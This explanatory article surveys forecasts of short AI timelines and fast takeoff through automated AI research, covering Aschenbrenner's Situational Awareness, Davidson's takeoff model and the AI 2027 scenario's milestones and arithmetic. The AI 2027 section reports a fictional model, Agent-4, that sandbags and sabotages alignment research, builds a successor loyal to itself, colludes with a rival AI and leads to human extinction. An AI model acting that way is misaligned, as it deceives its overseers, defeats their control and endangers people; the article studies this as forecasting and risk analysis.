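# Short AI timelines with fast takeoff through automated AI research

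## The claim and its terms

Short AI timelines with fast takeoff is the view that companies will have AI able to do AI research within a few years, and that this AI will then speed up its own development so much that superintelligence follows within months or a few years. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) argued for both predictions. In *AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, AI at the level of human experts begins automating AI research in early 2027, and superintelligence exists by the end of that year.

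The idea is now discussed seriously well outside forecasting circles. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, judge in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think an explosive acceleration could follow but do not predict that it will, and on their reading the gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would trigger it.

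### Dates, speeds and the loop between them

Timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. In January 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would exist by December 2030, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) by AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027. The stated level matters as much as the year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could take over every human occupation, though the two levels sound nearly the same.

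Takeoff is the time AI takes to go from matching human experts at AI research to far surpassing them, whereas a timeline is a date. Takeoff is "fast" here if it takes months or a few years. For example, if AI matches the experts in March 2031 and far surpasses them by that November, takeoff is fast because it took eight months.

The takeoff would be fast because of a software feedback loop, in which better AI does more AI research and so produces better AI, on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose a company has AI as good as its own researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 copies. The copies find a way to run the same AI with half the computation, so the company can now run 20,000 copies, which look for the next improvement. If the next halving takes twice as much work, the 20,000 copies will finish it in the same time as the first, and the pace holds steady. If each halving takes less than twice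 the work of the one before, the loop accelerates. If it takes more, the loop slows down and fades. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r, which is above 1 when a fully automated loop accelerates, 1 when it holds steady and below 1 when it fades. The loop can exist without being strong enough to cause a software-driven intelligence explosion, which would compress years of AI progress into months or less.

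The example increases the number of workers without making any of them cleverer. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that many recent mathematical models do the same, and so really describe a "labour explosion". Ord thinks this makes them something of a lower bound, since the AI could always work on its own intelligence instead.

To measure progress from both bigger training runs and better methods, forecasters usually use effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a company trains on three times the computation, with methods that need half as much for the same result, its effective compute rises sixfold. The unit is less precise than it looks, because judging what counts as "the same result" requires some way of measuring ability. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this in 2026 and now displays an index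 of benchmark performance by default.

Experiment compute is the computing power a company uses to test research ideas, for example by training two small models that differ in one detail and comparing them. Labour uplift is the factor by which AI multiplies the effective work of human researchers. Extra copies of an AI researcher add labour but no experiment compute, so labour uplift is larger than the resulting increase in the pace of progress. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, guessed that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. Jurkovic assumed that algorithms account for half of all AI progress, so AI as a whole would improve about 7.5% faster. The AI R&D progress multiplier in AI 2027 covers algorithmic progress but not growth in computing power, so in this example it would be 1.15. Readers who mistake a company's reported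 labour uplift for a progress multiplier will think the loop is much further along than it is.

### The milestones

Progress toward automated research depends on two skills, coding and research taste. Coding is easier to measure. The usual measure is time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. In March 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning that it succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes. Research taste is the ability to choose which experiments to run and judge what to conclude from them. For example, a team with a hundred ideas and enough computing power to test ten needs taste to choose which ten to test.

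| Milestone | Meaning | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | AI for which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | A researcher describes an experiment in a paragraph, and AI writes, runs and debugs all the code |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | AI that a company would prefer, working alone, to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | AI decides which training method to try next, tests it and drops it, with no researcher in the room |
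| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | One system matches or outdoes leading tax lawyers, bridge engineers and radiologists at their desks |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks | The gap between chess programs and grandmasters, but in nearly every field |

The AI Futures Project sets exact tests for these milestones. An Automated Coder, placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of its computing power, must keep the work going as fast as human coders without AI would. A Superhuman AI Researcher must also match, on 1% of the computing power, the research taste of a staff in which everyone is as good as the best researcher. TED-AI must be able to do 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. A superintelligence must exceed the best human by twice as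 much as the best human exceeds the median professional. The first two tests limit computing power because an AI engineer that cost more to run than the whole company would not speed up the work.

AI 2027 used a more demanding coding milestone, the superhuman coder. A company reaches it when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The superhuman coder should therefore arrive somewhat later than the Automated Coder, so forecasts for the two are not interchangeable.

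None of these thresholds is precise. Readers of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that no company will face the choice that defines the Automated Coder, so nobody could settle a dispute by observation, and that "virtually all" could exclude the hardest few per cent of tasks. A reply conceded the coding milestone's weaknesses but said that the alternatives had seemed worse. A high share of AI-written code is clearly not enough to meet the thresholds. Chan and colleagues relay Anthropic's report that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, but in August AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision.

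### Why software comes first

A feedback loop could also run through hardware, with AI designing better chips for its successors to run on. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because new chips and data centres take years to manufacture and build, whereas a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, on machines it already has. Some improvements to a model do require a new training run, however, and the largest runs can take three months or more.

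AI research is also well suited to automation because nearly all of it is done on computers, many of its results can be scored clearly, and AI companies know their own workflows better than anyone else's.

Existing chips could run an enormous AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. An AI working on a research task of up to eight hours produces around 500,000 tokens. That gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the tokens needed per day of work are off by a factor of ten. By comparison, frontier companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models. It also counts only labour, and all 20 million would have to share one company's compute for experiments.

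### From Good's machine to language models

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1959 and gave it its well-known form in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

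Ord notes that the argument implicitly relies on repetition, with the first machine building a second, which builds a third. Nothing in Good's premises fixes how large each step is. Every machine might design a better successor, but by a smaller margin each time, until the gains became negligible. Good's "unquestionably" was therefore too strong, and the present dispute about r is an attempt to settle how large the steps would be.

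For a long time, people mostly wrote separately about when human-level AI would arrive and how fast takeoff would be. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and others estimated the arrival date by asking when computers would match the brain's raw processing power. In 1988 Moravec predicted 2010, which he later changed to 2040. In a 2020 report, Ajeya Cotra instead estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, and arrived at a median date of 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued over whether takeoff would be fast or slow, mostly without giving dates. Ray Solomonoff and Moravec wrote equations for the feedback loop, in which AI sped up the improvement of computer hardware.

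Language models shifted the argument's focus to software and provided data for it. In Good's version, a machine had to surpass people at everything before the explosion began. A language model that writes code can contribute to AI research while it is still poor at many other things, so the feedback loop can start earlier and build gradually. Forecasters can also extrapolate from measured performance instead of having to reason from comparisons with the brain. Chan and colleagues estimate that the best systems could do research tasks lasting seconds in 2023 and tasks lasting hours to days by 2026. It is uncertain whether this trend will continue.

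### Early does not have to mean fast

Good's forecast shows that one of the two predictions can fail without refuting the other. He thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the year 2000, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good* lists among the failures. His error about the date does not change whether his reasoning about acceleration is sound.

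Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and preferred short timelines without fast takeoff. In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he said that a slower takeoff would be easier to make safe. A passage reproduced in *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, lists four combinations of early or late arrival with slow or fast takeoff, and describes "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" as the one many at OpenAI think is safest. Slow takeoff leaves time to learn from experience. Early arrival was supposed to make coordination easier. It was also supposed to make slow takeoff more likely by leaving less of a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that accumulates before anyone knows how to build advanced AI with it, and that the AI can then use all at once.

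Commenters in that discussion were not convinced. One observed that if advanced AI comes very early, companies will not yet have bought nearly as much computing power as they could, so they can still scale up quickly. The overhang argument seems stronger against a deliberate pause, when chips keep improving while AI research stands still, than against research that simply takes longer. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* later argued that Altman's plans for chip manufacturing conflicted with his own reasoning.

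In the AI Futures Project's simulations, by contrast, early arrival goes along with fast takeoff, partly because both depend on some of the same quantities. Improving research taste alone would drive an acceleration at least as steep as the one in AI 2027's takeoff model in 17% of all runs, and in 35% of the runs that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo is unsure that the link is real, because if AI takes longer, far more chips will be available when it arrives (Altman's overhang), and takeoff might then be extremely fast.

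### The most likely year and the median

A timeline forecast spreads probability over many years, and people summarize it by its mode or its median. The mode is the most likely year, and the median is the date by which the chance reaches 50%. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 48% split between later decades and never arriving. The mode is 2027, but the median falls near the end of 2029, and the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 is only 28%.

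AI forecasts are nearly always skewed toward later dates, because a milestone can arrive only a little sooner than expected but much later. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for the Automated Coder had a median of mid-2032, with a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027 and a 10% chance of arrival after 2085.

AI 2027 set its scenario close to its forecasters' mode, the year they considered most likely. In the supporting forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic, 2027 was one of the most likely years for the superhuman coder in every model. After allowing for factors outside the models, Lifland gave a median of 2030 and Jurkovic 2028, while a group of three outside forecasters gave 2033. When the project published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers, including The Guardian and The Independent, compared the old mode with a different kind of figure, the date the new model gives when every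 input is set to its median. They also mistook Lifland's inputs for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's median date for AI that at least matches top experts had moved from 2028 to December 2030. That is a real delay, but the group had never confidently predicted 2027.

In 2026 the AI Futures Project decided that its forecasts would describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed the companies down would not prove the forecasts wrong.

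### What has to hold

Getting from today's coding agents to superintelligence within a few years depends on four conditions, any of which could fail even if the others hold. AI has to take over coding, including the long, poorly specified projects that still need human engineers to step in. It also has to take over research judgement; otherwise a company can have its experiments coded in minutes but must still wait for people to decide which are worth running. The returns to research effort have to stay high enough for long enough that each improvement brings the next one sooner. Finally, there has to be enough computing power to run the experiments, since automation multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips they share stays the same.

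## Situational Awareness: from trend lines to automated researchers

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until the company fired him in April 2024. By his account, relayed in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and OpenAI considered this a leak. Two months later he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* and launched an investment fund based on its forecast. He therefore had a financial stake in the forecast, but he published most of his arithmetic, so readers can check it.

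In the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner extends past trends and finds it "strikingly plausible" that AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He calls such a system AGI, for artificial general intelligence. In the next chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, millions of copies of this AGI take over AI research and produce superintelligence, perhaps in less than a year.

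### Counting orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and half of one is a factor of about three. Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude of effective compute that separated past models, then estimates the number that companies could add by the end of 2027.

Part of the growth comes from bigger training runs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimated that GPT-4 (2023) took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2 (2019). Over the longer term, training computation had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner thought it would very likely grow by two more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, which would require a computing cluster costing tens of billions of dollars. He thought three was plausible, with a cluster costing $100 billion or more.

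The rest comes from better algorithms. On ImageNet, an image-recognition test, the computation needed for a given score fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The leading companies had stopped publishing their methods, so Aschenbrenner also looked at prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at its release as the much weaker GPT-3 had when it was released.

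| Orders of magnitude gained | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading company in 2027 could train an equally capable model in about a minute. Since the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about as large, Aschenbrenner expects a similar gain in ability.

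The trend lines alone fall slightly short of the jump Aschenbrenner wants to repeat. Compute and algorithms each add half an order of magnitude a year, which makes four orders in four years, less than the low end of that jump. To reach five, he needs either the cluster he called plausible or faster algorithmic progress than the trend.

He also explains why he puts so much of the probability of AGI on this decade. Nobody knows how much effective compute AGI requires, so he spreads his uncertainty over orders of magnitude of compute instead of years. Companies were on course to add more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, the old trend in chip performance, gave 1 to 1.5 per decade. This growth cannot last, because a trillion-dollar cluster is close to the most anyone could afford, and companies can redesign chips specially for AI only once. If AGI has not arrived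 within five to ten years, he writes, it might be a long way off.

The count leaves out the limited supply of training data. Meta's Llama 3 had trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a large public archive of web pages holds only about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Training on the same text repeatedly soon stops helping. Aschenbrenner concedes "a very real chance" that this shortage will stall progress. He bet that models would learn to improve through practice, as the Go program AlphaGo did by playing millions of games against itself.

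### Unhobbling

A much larger GPT-4 might still be only a better chatbot. Aschenbrenner uses "unhobbling" to describe the changes that turn a model into a worker by letting it use abilities it already has. For example, letting a model reason step by step instead of answering at once can improve its results on mathematics problems more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. In tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, the success rate of one underlying GPT-4 model rose from 5% to 20% with the additional training it had at release, and to nearly 40% with later training, tools and software to organise its work.

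*Situational Awareness* names three expected improvements: giving the model the background knowledge a new employee picks up in the first month, letting it use a computer as people do, and getting it to think for much longer. In 2024 a model could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, which Aschenbrenner equates with a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would be equivalent to months. In experiments with the board game Hex, a program given 1.2 orders of magnitude more computation for thinking played as well as one given one order of magnitude more for training. If language models allowed the same trade, four more orders of magnitude of computation for thinking would match about three for training, roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

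He does not add these gains to the five orders of magnitude because they are hard to put on one scale. The step from chatbot to researcher therefore depends on the part of the forecast least supported by measurement.

### From school grades to a research job

Aschenbrenner uses school levels to translate effective compute into ability. He compares GPT-2 to roughly a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary-school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and argues that another jump of the same size should produce something like an expert with a doctorate.

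Trent Kannegieter (2024), who worked in the machine-learning industry, criticized this conversion in *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article in the online magazine Lawfare. He pointed out that GPT-4 failed at things any competent teenager can do. The model could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but it might invent court cases for a legal brief, which people can trust a high-school student not to do. If its strengths and weaknesses are so unlike a person's, a single scale from preschool to doctorate hides the weaknesses that would keep it from doing a job.

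Aschenbrenner calls the comparison with school grades "difficult and flawed", and the best defence of his argument is that it doesn't need the comparison. It only requires AI to be competent at AI research. An AI could read papers, think of ideas, test them and interpret the results while remaining worse than a teenager at many other things. But without the school grades, counting orders of magnitude doesn't show how many are needed to automate research. It might take more than five, or three might be enough. Later forecasters tried to fill this gap with measured time horizons.

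Kannegieter also claimed that language models cannot reason, citing evidence that included GPT-4's accuracy of under 10% on arithmetic with numbers of five or more digits. Another piece of evidence was the best AI score on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, which was 43% compared with a human average of 84%. Models have since scored well above that human average, partly by thinking for longer before they answer. Longer thinking was one of the changes that Aschenbrenner had predicted and that Kannegieter had doubted would be enough.

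The objections about data and reliability have held up better. Much expertise exists only in experts' heads, so models can't be trained on it. An AI researcher that occasionally makes things up will build later work on its own fabrications. Even if it gets each step right 99% of the time, unless it catches its errors, it will complete a hundred-step project without a mistake only 37% of the time. Kannegieter also questioned the AlphaGo comparison, because most work doesn't end in a clear win or loss as a game of Go does.

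AI research is better placed here than most work because many of its results can be scored clearly, so a model can practise much of the job and check its own results. This does not apply to deciding which questions are worth studying, where the score may come months later or never. Kannegieter did not think any of the obstacles were permanent, but expected them to take more than three years to overcome. According to the article, even a ten-year delay would put AGI well ahead of 2060, the date that surveyed AI researchers gave for automating work like their own.

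### A decade of progress in a year

Aschenbrenner estimates how many automated researchers AI companies could run if the technology exists by 2027. He expects the companies to have chips equal to tens of millions of A100s by then. The A100 is an Nvidia chip that cost about $1 an hour to rent, and at the 2024 price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce around a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. At that rate, the chips could match nearly 200 million people working day and night, or about 100 million if the companies set aside half the chips for experiments.

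He assumes that far more capable models will cost no more per token, noting that prices had stayed about level from GPT-3 to GPT-4. His assumption about human thinking speed is shakier. It implies 48,000 tokens for an eight-hour day, but Chan and colleagues later estimated around 500,000 for a research task of up to eight hours. Their figure would reduce his 100 million automated researchers to about 10 million, which is still far more than the few hundred people he counts at a leading company.

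A company could also run fewer copies at higher speed. By one estimate he cites, it could replace 125 copies with a single copy running 25 times as fast. This would cut total output by four-fifths, but the company would finish work that has to be done in sequence sooner.

Human researchers were improving algorithms by half an order of magnitude a year, or five orders in a decade. To do that in one year, AI would have to make progress ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner estimates that many copies of an AI researcher, each running faster than a person, would increase research effort about a millionfold. Ten is the sixth root of a million, so his argument holds even if returns diminish so steeply that progress grows only as the sixth root of research effort.

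### The bottlenecks he raises

*Situational Awareness* treats experiment compute as the most serious bottleneck. A hundred million automated researchers would share the same chips and might spend most of their time waiting for results. Aschenbrenner answers that they could get at least ten times as much out of each chip. Many discoveries need only small experiments. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was trained on eight chips in a few days. Better judgement would also save compute. An intern at a leading company told him that a senior researcher kept turning down experiments because the results were predictable. Colleagues at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and low-value experiments would reduce the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. This evidence is informal, and only the top of the range reaches the factor of ten he needs,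 so the rest has to come from superhuman intuition and from efficiency gains that free up chips for more experiments. Later studies have tried to measure how much compute limits research.

Aschenbrenner considers the most compelling counterargument to be one from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to academics' lack of compute. Aschenbrenner replies that strong academics number only in the thousands, that most of them were not working on language models, and that they do not know the companies' unpublished methods. Even if this is all true, it does not show that compute was unimportant, because academics lacked compute too.

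The last part of a researcher's job may be the hardest to automate. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go at most ten times as fast. Aschenbrenner accepts this and expects it to delay the acceleration by a couple of years, though the length of the delay is a guess. In his slower timetable, AI engineers speed up work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, systems that automate over 90% of research at least triple the pace in 2027–28, and the tenfold acceleration comes in 2028–29. He expects partial automation to last no more than a few years because, at the pace AI has been improving, some further unhobbling or another generation of models should be enough to automate the rest.

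Algorithms must also have room to improve. Another five orders of magnitude in efficiency would only repeat the past decade's gains, and human brains learn from far less data than language models, which suggests that much better methods exist. Another 25 would be impossible, since it would mean training GPT-4 with a handful of arithmetic operations.

Finally, ideas get harder to find, so the automated researchers might only keep progress at its old pace. Aschenbrenner thinks that would be an implausible coincidence, because a company might need only thousands of researchers to keep up the pace for four more years, and it would have a hundred million. The loop then accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1, and fades if r is below 1. He roughly estimates that r is about 2, because algorithms became 100 times as efficient in four years while research effort at a leading company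 grew at most tenfold. But companies were also buying far more computing power in those years, and he counts everything the extra experiments contributed as a result of the researchers' effort.

His fallback argument does not depend on r. Even if the loop fades, such a large one-time increase in effort could bring several orders of magnitude of progress before then. He compares it to a country raising its science spending from 1% to 20% of GDP, which would speed up growth for decades, though not forever.

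### Davidson's model and the cost of crowding

Tom Davidson had worked out much of this a year earlier at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, with feedback from Aschenbrenner among others. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) measures takeoff from an earlier point, when AI could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, to when it could readily automate all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this requires four more orders of magnitude of effective compute, which would take eight years at half an order of magnitude a year. The estimate falls to five years if AI speeds up research and attracts investment along the way. Across simulations with varied assumptions, the median was three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5.

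Davidson, like Aschenbrenner, expected AGI to lead to superintelligence in under a year, but his model's median date for AGI was 2043. Much of the difference between their dates comes from their assumptions about how much training AGI requires. Davidson's middle estimate was 10<sup>36</sup> operations using 2020 algorithms, while Aschenbrenner relied only on the comparison with school grades. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, a later rerun of Davidson's model, lowered the requirement to about 10<sup>32</sup> and made one other change, which together moved full automation from 2040 to around 2030.

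Davidson also took uneven abilities more seriously. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gave about a 40% chance that going from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do 100% would take more than five years, because AI might find the first fifth easy and the rest very hard. Davidson noted that much of the evidence for a shorter transition treats intelligence as a single scale. The comparison to school grades has the same problem.

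Researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts, so the model penalizes crowding by raising research effort to a power below 1, by default 0.7. Kannegieter's earlier critique, *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, argued for a much harsher penalty and found that lowering the power to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. A million times the effort counts as about 16,000 times as much at 0.7 but only four times as much at 0.1, which is too little for Aschenbrenner's decade of progress in a year. However, 0.1 is extreme, because it means that ten times as many researchers accomplish only about a quarter more.

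Readers of the review replied that adding AI may not lead to as much duplicated work as adding people does. If AI takes over coding, and coding is half of the research cycle, the same researchers work twice as fast, with no new researchers to duplicate their work. Copies of a model can also share what they learn almost instantly. Both points suggest that 0.1 is too pessimistic for AI researchers, though faster researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

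## AI 2027: from coding agents to superintelligence in a year

Aschenbrenner and Davidson argued that a fast takeoff was likely. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes such a takeoff month by month, which neither of them did. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, from mid-2025 until after the takeoff.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, supplied the overall vision for AI 2027. In 2021 he had written a rougher scenario that got many things wrong but foresaw controls on chip exports, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. Eli Lifland, a forecaster, wrote the first draft of the new scenario in early 2024. Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, joined about six months later, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, forecast computing power and security. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote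 the text to make it more engaging. The team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They also ran about 25 war games and collected comments from more than 100 people.

Five numerical supplements accompany the story. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland explained that the forecast of computing power was built first and the story written to match, but that this was much less true of the timelines and takeoff forecasts. Those came late, when making the takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant rewriting most of the story. The authors used them to help space out the milestones, but otherwise mainly to explain views they already held. This is why superintelligence arrives in December 2027 in the story, while the takeoff supplement's median is April 2028.

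### Five models in two years

In the AI 2027 scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain trains Agent-1 mainly to help with AI research. By early 2026 the company's algorithms are improving 50% faster than they would without AI. Agent-1 solves well-specified coding problems quickly but fails at simple tasks that take many steps. In January 2027 Agent-2 is nearly as good as the best human experts at designing and running experiments, and each researcher becomes the manager of a team of AIs. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February.

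Two breakthroughs produce Agent-3 in March. The first lets the model reason in streams of numbers, which carry far more information than words but which people can't read. The second is a better way to have a model work on a problem at great length and then train it to reach the same answer quickly. Agent-3 is a superhuman coder, and OpenBrain uses it to build training exercises for the skills it lacks, including research taste. By June, algorithms are improving ten times as fast as they would with humans alone, although the pace would halve if the human researchers left. AI as a whole is improving only about five times as fast, because OpenBrain's stock of chips is still growing at its usual rate.

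| Model | Date | Research ability | Copies and speed | Algorithmic progress compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | Quick at well-specified coding, poor at long tasks | Not stated | 1.5 times, later 2 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Nearly matches top experts at running experiments; has better taste than a quarter of OpenBrain's scientists | Thousands | 3 times |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | Superhuman coder | 200,000, equal to 50,000 of the best human coder at 30 times human speed | 4 times, rising to 10 by June |
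| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human | 300,000, thinking at about 50 times human speed | About 50 times |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Twice as far above the best human as the best human is above a typical OpenBrain scientist | 400,000 | Not stated; the takeoff supplement uses 250 for this level |

The AI Futures Project called the events of 2027 roughly its median guess, but thought they could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so the year's progress might take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

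### Two endings, four months apart

By September, OpenBrain has evidence that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend. When testers add random noise to the model, it gets better at some alignment tasks, which suggests it had been doing them badly on purpose. The safety team asks to shelve Agent-4, but the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, a committee of executives and officials has to decide.

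In the first ending written for AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Agent-5 is superintelligent by the end of the year and wins the government's trust. It later makes a deal with the Chinese AI, which both countries mistake for a peace treaty. In 2030, an AI that the two systems designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

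In the other ending of AI 2027, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4, catch them contradicting one another and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can check, but it speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4 by then. OpenBrain loses its lead and recovers it only because the president makes its American competitors sell it most of their computing power. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, and humans keep control.

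Even the cautious ending delays superintelligence by only four months. At a fiftyfold pace, a two-month pause gives up about eight years of ordinary algorithmic progress, so a small lead becomes very valuable just when the company has most reason to stop. Checking the AI's work doesn't speed up at the same rate, and people already need several days to verify what Agent-3 does in one. A closer race would leave even less room for delay. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the scenario, two American competitors are only one month behind.

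In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander argues that if takeoff takes a year, there is no time for a public campaign or new laws, and safety depends on a company's leaders, its alignment team and whatever objections its staff raise. Lifland told AXRP that the authors had tried to write an ending with a much longer slowdown but couldn't make the international politics believable. They don't recommend the slowdown they did write, because it relies on luck. Their later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes what they would prefer. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040.

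### Why 200,000 coders only quadruple the pace

The committee's choice is this hard only if takeoff takes about a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) argues that it could, starting with the modest effect of Agent-3.

A superhuman coder might write the code for an experiment 100 times as fast, but it would barely speed up the rest of the research cycle. The company can gain much from it only by using its unlimited coding labour to get more out of its chips.

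The largest gain comes from concentrating chips on the best project. Suppose a team has 20% of the company's chips. Giving it all of them today might make it only 1.5 times as fast, because most of the chips would sit idle while the team wrote its next experiment. If the code took almost no time to write, the team could go about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this flexibility speeds up research as a whole by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They add a factor of 1.2 to 2 for choosing smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 for catching bugs and stopping failed runs early, and 1.1 to 1.5 for experiments that test more at once. They then subtract up to 20% because copies of the same AI share blind spots. Multiplying these together gives 5.8, which they round down to 5, though the story uses 4.

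### From decades to months

The forecast starts with a superhuman coder in March 2027 and assumes the company's stock of chips stays fixed. For each milestone, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long the human staff would need to get there from the previous one without AI help, then divide that time by the AI R&D progress multiplier. They add a milestone, the superintelligent AI researcher, between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence. This AI's lead over the best human researcher is twice that person's lead over the company's median researcher.

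| Step | Years for humans alone (median) | Multiplier at start and end | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to Superhuman AI Researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman AI Researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |
| Total | 118 | | About 10 months |

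The multiplier rises during each step as the AI improves. At a constant 5, the first four years of work would take almost ten months, and at a constant 25 they would take two. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the multiplier grows exponentially from one value to the other. For a step that would take humans Y years, with a multiplier that rises from a to b, the calendar time is then

Y × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a).

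For the first step, this is 4 × (0.2 − 0.04) ÷ 1.61, or 0.4 years. The published median is slightly lower, at 0.3 years, because the forecast includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a Superhuman AI Researcher. The other two results match the published ones.

The published median for the whole takeoff is 13 months, although the medians of its separate steps add up to 10. The whole has a higher median because each step could take far longer than expected but only a little less.

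Dividing the 95-year estimate by the multiplier is valid even though ideas get harder to find, because the estimate already allows for the difficulty of the last step and the multiplier compares humans and AI working on the same problems. But a high multiplier doesn't increase the number of discoveries left to make. If research at the ordinary pace would run out of improvements after ten years, research at 100 times that pace would run out in about five weeks.

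### Where the years come from

The four-year estimate for the first step is a weighted guess across several possibilities. AI might need only new training exercises to learn research taste, which would take people about two years to build. It might instead need exercises that use much more computing power, or a scientific advance, either of which would take about five years.

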